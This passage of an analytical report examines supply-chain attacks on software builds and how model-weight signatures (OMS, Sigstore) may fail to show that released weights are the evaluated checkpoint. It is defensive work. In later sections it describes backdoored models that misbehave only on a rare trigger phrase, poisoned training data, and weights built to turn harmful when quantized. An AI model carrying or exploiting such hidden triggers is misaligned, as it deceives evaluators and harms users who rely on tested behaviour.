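The second level requires a hosted build service and a record whose origin anyone can authenticate. This stops an impostor from uploading a fake TanStack package, because the impostor can't get a record that names TanStack's repository. The third level also requires the build service to isolate builds. One build must not be able to put false material into a cache that another build uses, or otherwise affect a later build's environment. Builds also must not be able to reach the service's own secrets, such as the key that signs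 the records. TanStack's attacker did all of these things, so the maintainers are right that a system meeting the third level would have stopped this attack.

They also call the records accurate. Each entry was true, but someone who read the records in the ordinary way would have come to a false conclusion. SLSA defines a build record as a statement that a build system produced certain files by carrying out a certain build. The malicious packages came out of the right run on the right system, but TanStack's instructions did not produce them, and the large extra file was not part of the build's intended output.

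Proper use of build records means checking that a package came from the expected build system, repository and release process, not just that its record is valid. The maintainers concede that the malicious TanStack packages would have passed this check. A user could have required a build system that meets the third level, but that would also have blocked TanStack's clean releases, because they came from the same system.

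The maintainers also suggest an alarm for when a failed run publishes a package, which should not happen. Both of the runs that published malicious packages failed, so the alarm would have caught them, possibly within minutes. But standard tools for checking build records do not check whether the run succeeded, and an attacker whose malware did not break the tests would not have set off the alarm.

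TanStack focused more on the lack of approval for individual releases. Once a project has set up this kind of publishing, any code that runs inside its release process can obtain the credential. As one remedy, TanStack considered going back to short-lived passwords with a manual review. The tests had failed on May 11, so a reviewer would have had a clear reason to reject the release.

The third level protects the build service from its users, but everyone still has to trust the service itself, including its hardware and the staff who run it. This limit matters more for the SolarWinds case, because the intruders controlled the build server. If such a server also signs the build records, it can compile other code and then sign a record naming the approved source code. Isolation would have made the intruders' work harder, because their tool, SUNSPOT, stayed on the server from one build to the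 next. They would have had to compromise whatever prepared the machine for each new build.

Isolation doesn't help much either if a project deliberately fetches a component that turns out to be malicious, because that component is allowed to run inside the build. At the third level it can't steal the signing key, but it can still change the program, and the build service will sign an accurate record of the result. The maintainers write that no rule for judging the record can fix this.

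Even a perfectly reliable build record shows only which source code went into a build, not whether anyone reviewed it. SLSA has since added a separate kind of record that shows how each change entered the repository, who was involved and whether the project's review rules were met. A user would need both records to trace a finished file back to the review of its source code. Few organisations could check all this for every component they use, so SLSA's maintainers propose that a trusted checker do it once and sign a summary of the result.

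After the attack, TanStack removed the unsafe trigger, switched off its shared caches and tied its build components to fixed versions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. In July, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) announced that GitHub had also changed npm and GitHub Actions to disrupt such attacks. But malicious packages with valid build records kept appearing. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described a further case in September.

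### SolarWinds' new build system

SolarWinds concluded that it should not rely on any single build server. Its white paper on the redesigned system, *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), describes three stages of changes.

On January 25, 2021, six weeks after learning of the backdoor, SolarWinds released a version of Orion that it had checked in a new way. It traced the compiled programs back to their source files and compared those files' digests with the digests of the files in the repository. This would expose a tool like SUNSPOT only if the digests were computed from the files the compiler actually read, and the white paper does not explain how SolarWinds obtained them.

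By July 2021 the company had recreated its build environment on Amazon's cloud service and added more security controls. It then began moving its more than 40 products to an entirely new system.

The new system creates a machine for each task and destroys it when the task is finished, so malware like SUNSPOT cannot remain on a machine until a later build.

SolarWinds also builds each product more than once. Developers use what the company calls the standard environment, which fetches the source code from GitHub, builds the product and signs a record of every step. A validation environment then repeats the build. It has no internet connection, almost nobody has access to it, and it receives jobs only through a controlled message channel. Both environments send their signed records to a shared database, where SolarWinds can check whether the same version of the source produced the same files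 in each. A third environment runs security checks.

SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, an information sheet from 2023, adds that no single person has access to all three environments. This guards against a dishonest employee as well as an outsider with one employee's password. The company had more than 500 engineers by the time of the white paper and did not want to depend on all of them being honest. Under its rules, developers decide in detail how to build their products but have "zero control" over how the system checks them.

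For this reason SolarWinds decided against GitHub Actions, the service TanStack later used. Projects on GitHub Actions define every build step in files in their own repository, so a developer who can change those files can also remove the security checks. TanStack's attacker was an outsider who exploited an unsafe job the project had defined for itself, and did not need to change the files.

Nearly everything public about the new system comes from SolarWinds, which had an interest in making it look good. The information sheet mentions regular audits and attempts by hired testers to break in, but gives no results. The company's accounts also differ on how many times it builds each product. The white paper describes two environments that build and a third that checks, while the information sheet calls all three build environments. The chief executive said in Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Experimenting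 With New Software Build System* that with two or three parallel systems, an attacker would have to succeed three times in the same way. If only two environments build the product, the attacker would have to succeed only twice.

### Getting identical files from the same source

The company builds the same source code in two environments and goes ahead with the release only if the digests of the two files match.

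This works only if two honest builds give exactly the same file, and usually they don't. Many build tools write the current time into the program, for example. Two builds of the same source a couple of minutes apart then have completely different digests, and the comparison raises a false alarm every time. Shortly after the SolarWinds attack, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation wrote that almost no software could be rebuilt identically, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. He expected that changing this would not be easy and would take longer for software whose source code is secret. (Training an AI model is harder still to repeat exactly.)

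SolarWinds needed a different way to make repeated builds match for each kind of software. For its Java products, a setting in the build tool removes timestamps and other details that vary between builds. But it delivers some of these products as Windows installers, which it could not make identical. It therefore compares the Java files inside and records the installer's digest separately. The company argues that this is enough because all the code that runs is in the Java files.

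That leaves a small gap, because a Windows installer can run its own commands and an intruder could add a file to it after the company compared the Java files. To close the gap, SolarWinds would have to unpack the finished installer on another machine and account for everything in it. 3CX would have needed this kind of check too, because it did not compile the Microsoft library itself.

### Which attacks a comparison would catch

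Comparing builds is a good defense against SUNSPOT. A second environment with its own copy of the repository would have compiled the genuine source file, so the two builds of Orion would have had different digests. That mismatch would have given SolarWinds a reason to investigate before signing either build, even if it knew nothing about the malware.

The comparison would also have caught the CCleaner attack if Gorelik is right that someone altered a runtime file on the build machine, as long as the second machine had a clean copy of that file. But two builds normally need the same version of the compiler and its libraries to produce identical files, so the simplest way to set up a second machine is to copy the first. If the first already has an altered runtime file, or a tampered linker like the one Kaspersky found, both machines will add the same malware and the digests will match.

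An attacker can also alter both environments separately. A KPMG consultant told Cybersecurity Dive that this takes twice the effort and is impractical for most attackers most of the time. That seems fair, but the attackers who compromised 3CX got into both its Windows and Mac build environments. Those environments built different products and were not meant to check each other, so the break-in doesn't show that the same group could have defeated SolarWinds' system. Still, a second environment adds much less protection if the same passwords open both.

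Comparing builds cannot detect a malicious change that an intruder has already put in the repository, because every environment will compile the same bad source code and A(s′) will equal B(s′). To keep such changes out, SolarWinds relies on a colleague reviewing each change before it enters the repository. SUNSPOT's makers avoided the repository, but if comparing builds proved effective, the next intruders would have more reason to target it.

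The same problem arises with third-party components. If both environments download a malicious version of a library such as Axios, they will build the same malicious program. ReversingLabs suspected that the 3CX attackers had replaced files in the repository that supplied Electron, in which case a second build would not have helped. SolarWinds keeps its own store of approved components and does not let its builds fetch anything directly from the internet. It also checks whether a component's code has changed while its version number has stayed the same. This check would catch a swapped file, but not a new version that was malicious from the start.

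Finally, comparing builds does not detect a malicious file made outside the build process. The ASUS attackers patched and signed an old copy of the Live Update updater, so repeating the builds of real releases would not have revealed it. To stop that attack, the signing system would have had to refuse any file without matching records from two builds, and even this would have failed if the attackers had copied the signing key.

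### Builds by outsiders

TanStack's source code is public, so people outside the project can build its packages. SLSA's maintainers recommend this as a complement to build records. An independent group builds each release on its own machines, then either compares the result with the official package or offers its own copy for download. TanStack's altered cache would not have reached those machines, so the group's packages would have lacked the extra 2.3-megabyte file. The difference would have been obvious whether or not the official build record was valid.

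SolarWinds customers can't repeat a build of Orion, because its source code is secret. In June 2022, SolarWinds announced that it would release parts of its build system as open-source software, which lets other companies copy the design but doesn't let customers repeat a build. The company also publishes digests of the components in its products, but customers can use those only to confirm that the files are the ones SolarWinds meant to ship. They still have to trust that SolarWinds compared two builds beforehand and that the builds matched.

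## How model weights are signed

People who download an AI model usually can't repeat its training, just as SolarWinds' customers can't repeat a build of Orion. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) points out that nobody can find malicious behavior in a model just by looking at its weights. The developer's signature is therefore one of the few things a user can check.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard way to make such signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the software on April 4, 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) followed in June and describes the format.

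### One signature for a whole folder

A model usually arrives as a folder, while a Windows program often arrives as a single installer. The folder contains the weights, sometimes split across several large files, and a configuration file that describes the model's structure. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model works with.

If the developer signs each file separately, someone could combine the signed tokenizer from one release with the signed weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason for a new format. If the developer instead signs the whole folder as one block, a user who needs only a few of the files has to download and hash all of them.

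OMS signs a list instead:

1. The signing tool computes a digest for every file, using SHA-256 unless the developer chooses another hash function.
2. It puts the digests in one list, next to the files' names and their places in the folder.
3. It signs the list, then saves the list and the signature in a small separate file, normally called model.sig, with the information needed to check them. The model's own files stay as they were.

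To check a model, the tool verifies the signature on the list. It then computes the digests of the files on the user's disk and compares them with the signed list. Without this comparison, the user would know that the developer had signed the list but not whether the files match it.

### A model with three files

Suppose a developer releases a model with weights w, a tokenizer t and a configuration file c. The signed list is

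L = {(model.safetensors, H(w)), (tokenizer.json, H(t)), (config.json, H(c))}

and the signature is s = Sign(private key, H(L)). The files that reach the user produce a list L′. The model passes if Verify(public key, H(L), s) succeeds and L′ = L.

If an attacker changes one number in the weights, the first digest in L′ will no longer match the one in L, and the model will fail verification even though the other two files are intact. The attacker could put the new digest in L, but then the signature on L would be invalid.

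Verification also fails if a file is missing. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted config.json, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

The tool has to compare the whole lists to catch the missing file. If it only looked up each digest it found, the two remaining files would both be on the signed list and the model would pass. *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a note on a change to the project's code, warns that checking this way could also miss a renamed file or two files with swapped names.

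An added file is not on the signed list, so the model normally fails verification. But Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore unlisted files. This is convenient for a user who keeps notes in the same folder, but it would also let through a file added by an attacker. That file is harmless only if the software that loads the model never opens it.

The developer can also leave files off the list when signing. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* says this is for files that do not affect the model's behavior or that the developer will not distribute. By default, the tool skips only files that Git, the version-control program, uses for its own records. If the developer wrongly left out tokenizer.json, an attacker could replace it without invalidating the signature. The weights would be unchanged, but the model would receive the wrong numbers for the user's text.

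### Keys, logins and a public log

To sign a model with OMS, the developer can use a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate, or a certificate from a public or company authority. The tool can also use a private key kept in a hardware device. With a plain key or a self-signed certificate, the user needs some other way to find out who owns the key.

The remaining option is Sigstore, an open-source signing system that doesn't require the developer to look after a long-lived key. The person signing the model logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated job can instead prove its identity through the service it runs on, such as GitHub Actions. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

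Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public, append-only list. The signature file includes proof of the log entry, so users can still check the model after the certificate has expired.

Users must specify which identity and login provider they expect, because anyone with a Google account can get a certificate in their own name. For its older signed Granite models, IBM tells users to look for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login service.

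A Sigstore signature passes the check only if it has an entry in a public log, so someone who took over a developer's login would have to leave a record there. This would make it harder to sign files in secret, as the ASUS attackers may have done with a copied key.

The log doesn't block unauthorised signatures, and it exposes them only if somebody at the company is watching. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it says that, because of this monitoring, a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company". Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells developers to watch for their own identity in the log, but the project was still working on a tool for doing so. If an insider alters a model just before its planned release, the company will see a log entry it expects.

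Attackers can also steal a short-lived credential while it is still valid, as happened at TanStack.

### Why short-lived certificates would not have stopped SolarWinds

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group with more than 40 partners, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends OMS. It warns that traditional signing keys can leak and let attackers sign malicious files, "as in the SolarWinds incident", and presents short-lived certificates as an emerging alternative.

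SolarWinds is the wrong example of a stolen signing key, because SUNSPOT replaced source code before the software was signed as usual, so the intruders had no need to steal one. Stuxnet, whose makers used certificates stolen from Realtek and JMicron, would have been a much better example.

The mistake matters because short-lived certificates would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. If SolarWinds had used Sigstore in 2020, its release process would have proved its identity, received a new certificate and signed the altered version of Orion. The log would have shown a normal signing event for a planned release. Customers would have received the same backdoor, even though the certificate would soon have expired and left no key to steal.

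CoSAI also writes that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that produces a file and the one that handles the signing keys. The SolarWinds attackers, however, needed to control only the build server.

Elsewhere in the paper, CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider at the developer could alter it between the end of training and publication. CoSAI also sees value in a second signature at publication. If the two lists of digests match, the files did not change between the two signings, though this does not show that anyone evaluated them. Google (2025) hopes that training software will eventually sign models automatically, without any change to the developer's training code.

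### Who signs models

NVIDIA began signing models shortly before version 1.0 came out. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal a change made after training but before signing.

The catalogue puts a "Signed" badge on these models. To check a signature, users download NVIDIA's public certificate from the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Keeping an earlier copy of the certificate, or getting it from somewhere else, would protect against this.

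One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that Meta released those exact weights.

The first models IBM signed were Granite 4.0, released in early October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). IBM announced that it had signed all the 4.0 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It continues to sign new versions, although it still calls the feature experimental in *Granite trust, safety and security*.

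IBM's models up to version 4.2 use Sigstore, but from version 5.0 users check a chain of certificates that leads to the certificate authority DigiCert. They also have to compare the certificates' digests with those on IBM's website, because many other companies have DigiCert certificates and a valid chain alone doesn't show that the signer was IBM.

On Hugging Face, IBM's signature is a file in the model's folder, and users run the check themselves. In April 2025 Red Hat expressed hope for integration with Hugging Face, and there is no clear sign that it has happened since. The "verified" label that the site puts on some changes to a model's folder comes from a separate system for signing individual changes. In the forum discussion *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user complained that some of the keys were not publicly available, so the check could give a different result on the user's own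 machine.

Kaggle, a similar site owned by Google, has experimented with signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model during upload, in the name of the uploader's account. This takes no effort from the developer, but users have to trust Kaggle to sign what the developer sent. CoSAI's claim that model signing completely removes the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model is true only if the developer signs the model before handing it over.

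It is unclear whether Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI or Alibaba's Qwen team sign the weights they publish. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group behind OMS, has moved from Google to OpenAI, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has adopted the format.

Software also doesn't always check existing signatures. NVIDIA's NIM, a product for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users check the signature in a separate step. A checksum catches a damaged download, but an attacker who can change both the file and the expected checksum can bypass it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that checks signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

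The format is used for more than models. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how the company uses it to sign folders of instructions and scripts that AI agents can follow.

### How long a check takes

Signing the list is quick. Hashing the files takes most of the time, and the time grows in proportion to the model's size.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured how long hashing and signing took for several models. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Once the digest was ready, signing it on a graphics processor (GPU) took about 9 milliseconds.

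GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards. At the same speed, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes, and a one-terabyte model about 50 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives similar estimates of several minutes for 100 gigabytes and tens of minutes for models approaching a terabyte. But it also estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, so these figures are best treated as rough.

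A few minutes of checking hardly matter to someone who downloads a model once, since downloading 100 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes more than 13 minutes anyway. The delay matters more to a company that loads large models many times a day, because CoSAI recommends checking a model again just before loading it, in case somebody has altered the files on disk since the first check. Gan and Ghodsi also favor checking before every use, and cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

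The OMS tool can speed up hashing by dividing large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashing them in parallel, which makes the signed list longer. Sentry instead hashes the weights on the GPU, after loading them there to run the model. Its fastest method was usually between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The gain was largest with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special instructions for, the gain was at most about 30 times on the main test card and 52 times on a data-center GPU.

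A user can't check an existing OMS signature this way, though. Sentry hashes the weights in small blocks and combines the results, which gives a different value from the file's normal SHA-256 digest. The developer would have to sign Sentry's value too, and the user would still need to check the tokenizer and configuration file separately.

### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that somebody can sign about a model:

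- An integrity claim gives the model's digest.
- A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, such as the training data.
- A property claim describes something about the finished model, such as its score on a benchmark.

The list for the three-file model contains only an integrity claim. A provenance claim is equivalent to a build record for software. CoSAI added property claims because a model's files and training history may not be enough to understand how it behaves.

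A signature shows who made a claim, but not whether it is true. CoSAI says users should decide whose claims to accept, and trust a signer less if a claim proves false. This gives developers a reason to be honest, but a developer may still sign a false provenance claim in good faith if an intruder controls the training system.

The paper also sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, the developer treats the model as a sealed object and signs its contents. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and other material used to make it. For example, a company that adapted a signed Granite model would sign the result and refer to IBM's signature. If the original were found to be compromised, users could then identify which models were affected.

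The third level adds detailed signed records of how a model was developed and what properties it has. An organisation's software can then apply rules automatically, such as rejecting any model trained on data the organisation does not trust.

The signatures that NVIDIA and IBM tell users to check are integrity claims, the first level. The OMS format has an optional space for other information, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as still to come. Some work on provenance claims already exists in a separate project, which aims to produce SLSA build records for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google's cloud service.

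Developers are still discussing how to combine these records. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that model signatures, build records and inventories of a model's components can use the same underlying format. The position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes using Sigstore to let developers sign their models and prove facts about their training data. OpenSSF has set up a group on the provenance of models throughout their development and use, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones*.

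Property claims seem to be the least developed of the three. CoSAI gives a signed test score as an example, but neither NVIDIA's nor IBM's instructions for checking a model include a signed evaluation result.

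## Does a signature on model weights show that they are the ones evaluated?

A valid signature shows only that someone with the developer's key or login signed a list of digests, and that the files on the user's disk match the list. Developers usually run safety tests on a particular checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Whether the signed files are that checkpoint depends on what happened inside the company between the tests and the signing, which users can't see.

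### The four premises for a model

With a program, the user wanted to conclude that the file was the reviewed release. With a model, the user wants to conclude that the files are the evaluated checkpoint. The premises become:

1. The files that arrived are exactly the files that were signed.
2. Only the developer's authorised release process used the signing key.
3. What that process signed was the evaluated checkpoint, with nothing changed.
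4. The data, models and tools that the developer took from others were sound.

Premise 1 holds at least as well for model weights as for software. The signed list has a digest of each whole file, so a listed file has no unsigned area like the one where the 3CX attackers hid their data. The main exception is a file that the developer left off the list.

Premise 2 is no easier to verify for a model than for a program. An intruder who copies a key, as may have happened at ASUS, or steals a short-lived credential, as at TanStack, can sign any folder of weights.

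Premise 3 is the weak point because "a malicious or compromised insider" could alter a model between training and publication, as CoSAI's paper on model signing warns. A compromised insider can be an honest employee whose account an intruder has taken over, which is how the attackers got into 3CX.

The same CoSAI paper says that a valid signature rules out tampering between the signing and the user's check, which assumes that nobody else has the key. The paper is less accurate when it tells users that an integrity claim assures them that the model is the one the producer "intended to release". This contradicts its own warning. SolarWinds did not intend to release a backdoor, but its signature was valid.

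Some changes before signing are routine. A developer may convert the tested weights to another file format, split them into smaller files or store the numbers with less precision. Each step changes the digests and gives an intruder an opportunity to change something else.

The first three premises are enough to show that the files are the evaluated checkpoint, so premise 4 has a different role here than it does for software. A software reviewer reads the company's own source code, so a bad library can get into the program without the reviewer seeing it. Evaluators test the finished model, after the training data and any borrowed model have had their effect.

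Premise 4 still affects how much the evaluation is worth. The position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* warns of models trained on poisoned data or with a vulnerable version of a training framework. Evaluators would then have tested a bad model, and the developer could sign that same model. Spoczynski and Melara point out that models also depend on libraries and hardware drivers. If a user loads the right weights with a tampered library, the model may not behave as it did in the tests.

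### Two chances of 1 in 1,000

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone alters a model inside the developer before signing, and the same chance that someone alters it afterwards, on a download site for example. Call the first chance p and the second q, and assume that they are independent. For a user who doesn't check the signature, the chance of having an altered model is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.001999,

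or almost 2 in 1,000.

Suppose the user checks the signature and it is valid. If the check catches every later alteration, q drops out and the chance is p, which is 1 in 1,000. But someone who alters the files later might also have the developer's key, and the check would miss that alteration. If this is true of one in a hundred later alterations, the chance becomes about 1.01 in 1,000.

A valid signature doesn't change the probability that the weights are the ones evaluated, because the developer's signing system accepts both altered and tested checkpoints and produces a valid signature for either.

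The signature halves the total risk in this example only because the two chances are equal. For a model from an unfamiliar download site, q might be 1 in 100 and p only 1 in 10,000. A valid signature would then remove about 99% of the risk. If the two figures were reversed, it would remove only about 1%.

An alteration before signing makes the released model differ from the tested one only if it happens after the evaluation. Suppose that, of the 1 in 1,000, 0.4 comes from alterations before the evaluation and 0.6 from alterations after it. When the weights are altered before the evaluation, the evaluators test the altered version and may or may not notice anything wrong. Comparing the digests of the tested and signed files would reveal the later alterations, but detecting the earlier ones would depend on the tests.

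### What signatures are good for

A model can pass through several organisations on its way to the user, such as a public download site, a mirror and the user's own company's storage system. A signature lets the user detect a change to the files wherever they came from, so the user doesn't have to trust every organisation that handled them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* lists replacing a model with a malicious one among the main risks of open models, and reports that attackers have already exploited some of the risks it describes.

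Signing also makes clear who is accountable for a model. If a researcher finds something malicious in signed weights, the developer can't easily blame an impostor. It has to explain how it came to sign the files or show that it lost control of its key. CCleaner's valid signature similarly pointed analysts towards Piriform's own systems.

CoSAI expects companies with better security to earn more trust and a larger market share once users can reliably tell who made a model. Its claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" goes too far. A signature protects a developer from blame for files it did not sign, but it is also evidence that the signed files came from that developer.

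These benefits depend on somebody checking the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, notes that companies running signed models still have to set up the checks by hand. CoSAI wants download sites to check signatures too, and to reject models that have invalid signatures or contain files that aren't on the signed list.

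### Employees who can already sign

The attackers who broke into Piriform and SolarWinds spent months getting the access they needed. An employee who prepares releases at an AI company may already be able to read the weights, put files in the release folder and request a signature.

A hardware module or a transparency log would not stop this employee, because the request would look like any other planned release. If a second person had to approve the request, they could not tell by looking through billions of numbers that some were wrong. They would have to compare the files with a trusted record of what the evaluators tested.

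The employee would not have to create a malicious model either, because a developer may already have unsuitable versions on its servers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and also has a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Anthropic doesn't offer these models for download, but a company that publishes weights could have similar versions and sign the wrong one. An honest employee could also do this by typing the wrong folder name into a script.

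The substitution could be hard to spot. TanStack's malicious packages were conspicuously large, but two checkpoints from the same training run normally have the same number of weights, so their files can be exactly the same size. The file size can also stay the same if an insider slightly retrains the tested checkpoint before release.

Companies can reduce p by limiting who can reach the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and stricter access controls for that model's checkpoints. These measures should make tampering harder for most employees and for intruders using their accounts. They help less against the few people whose jobs require handling the unencrypted weights.

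### Weights can't be read, and training can't be repeated

FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor by turning compiled programs back into readable code. An investigator who suspects a model can test it but can't search it for added lines of code, because the weights were never readable code. According to CoSAI, failures in AI systems are often subtle and may become apparent only over many interactions.

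Comparing two builds of the weights, as SolarWinds' redesigned system does for software, is not practical either. Some software developers have become good at producing identical builds. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, could be rebuilt exactly.

Training a large model a second time just to check the first would be extremely expensive, and the digests would probably differ anyway, because different machines can round the results of calculations differently. Liu and Tsai found such differences in a much smaller calculation. They repeated a publisher's measurement of which weights mattered most in its model, using the same text and the same version of the software. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 5 parts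 in 100,000.

That calculation only ran the model over some text. Training repeatedly runs a model over text and adjusts the weights each time, so small early differences can affect everything that follows. A mismatch between two training runs would therefore not show that anyone had tampered with either.

### Evaluators test the file that ships

In one respect, weights are easier to check than software. A software reviewer reads source code, but the company signs a compiled program. Evaluators run the weights themselves, so if the developer releases the same files, there is no compilation step to verify.

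If each file the developer released has the same digest as the corresponding file the evaluators tested, and neither set has extra files, then the released model is the tested one. This is true even if an intruder controlled the training servers. Nobody needs to repeat the training or understand the weights to compare the digests.

SolarWinds had no approved file to compare with the one it signed, but an AI developer has the model files on disk during the tests. For the comparison to work, someone has to record a digest of the weights, tokenizer and configuration file during the tests and keep it where an attacker cannot change it. Otherwise, an intruder could replace both the weights and the digest so that they match.

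Matching digests also don't show that the model is safe. Someone who tampered with the weights before the evaluation could have trained the model to misbehave only when it received a rare phrase. The evaluators might never use that phrase, and the developer would then release the same weights they had tested. The CCleaner attackers similarly sent their second stage only to selected computers.

Outside evaluators often can't make the comparison themselves. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to "the final checkpoint" and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the company's servers. METR could observe how the model behaved, but API access doesn't provide the files needed to compute a digest, so METR had to rely on OpenAI for which checkpoint was answering.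 OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication.

### Fine-tuned and quantized models

Many people modify a model before they run it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task. This changes some of the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. The company that did the fine-tuning can sign the new version, but the developer ran its safety tests on the original version.

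An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without changing the original weights. Spoczynski and Melara also describe systems that combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. In such a system, the main model's signature can still be valid even though the combination may behave in a way that nobody evaluated.

Quantization is even more common among people who run models on their own computers. It stores the weights with less precision, for example in 4 bits each, so that a large model takes up less memory. Someone other than the developer often quantizes the model and publishes the result. That person can sign the smaller file, but as Liu and Tsai explain, the signature shows only where the file came from. A dishonest publisher could add a backdoor before signing the file, and the signature would still be valid.

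Unlike training, quantization is short enough to repeat. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized weights, on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything their method needed to reproduce the files, because none fully described the computer setup that had produced them.

Liu and Tsai nevertheless tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four of the collections. Seven matched exactly after they worked out a compiler setting and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. An outsider could therefore confirm that these seven files came from the full-precision weights that the publisher had supplied, though no one can do the same for the training itself.

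Reproducing a quantized file shows only that nobody interfered with the quantization. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that their method does not protect against full-precision weights designed to become harmful when quantized. Evaluators who tested only the full-precision version could also miss the harm, even if the digest matched.

### Hosted models

Users of ChatGPT or Claude never receive the weights, so they have no files to compare with a signed list. The company could check signatures on its own servers before loading a model, which would help it detect tampering with its stored copies, but users would still see only the model's answers and the name the company gave it.

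A model's name does not identify a specific checkpoint. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a model called Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint under the same name. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) quotes the institute's results. The newer checkpoint broke through one simulated computer network in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Someone relying on the earlier results would have underestimated the newer checkpoint's capabilities.

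The weights can also stay the same while the service changes. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Their weights would have the same digest even though the services respond differently. A digest of the weights therefore has to come with a description of the safeguards in place during the tests.

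### Llama 4 and o3: different models without any tampering

A developer can also choose to release a different model from the one tested. On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

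In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

LMArena then ranked the version that Meta had released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. If Meta had signed the released weights, the signature would have been valid, but users would still have had the wrong score for their model. A digest published next to each LMArena score would have shown immediately that the released weights were not the ones first scored.

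OpenAI's o3 also changed between testing and release. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version OpenAI released the following April scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium.

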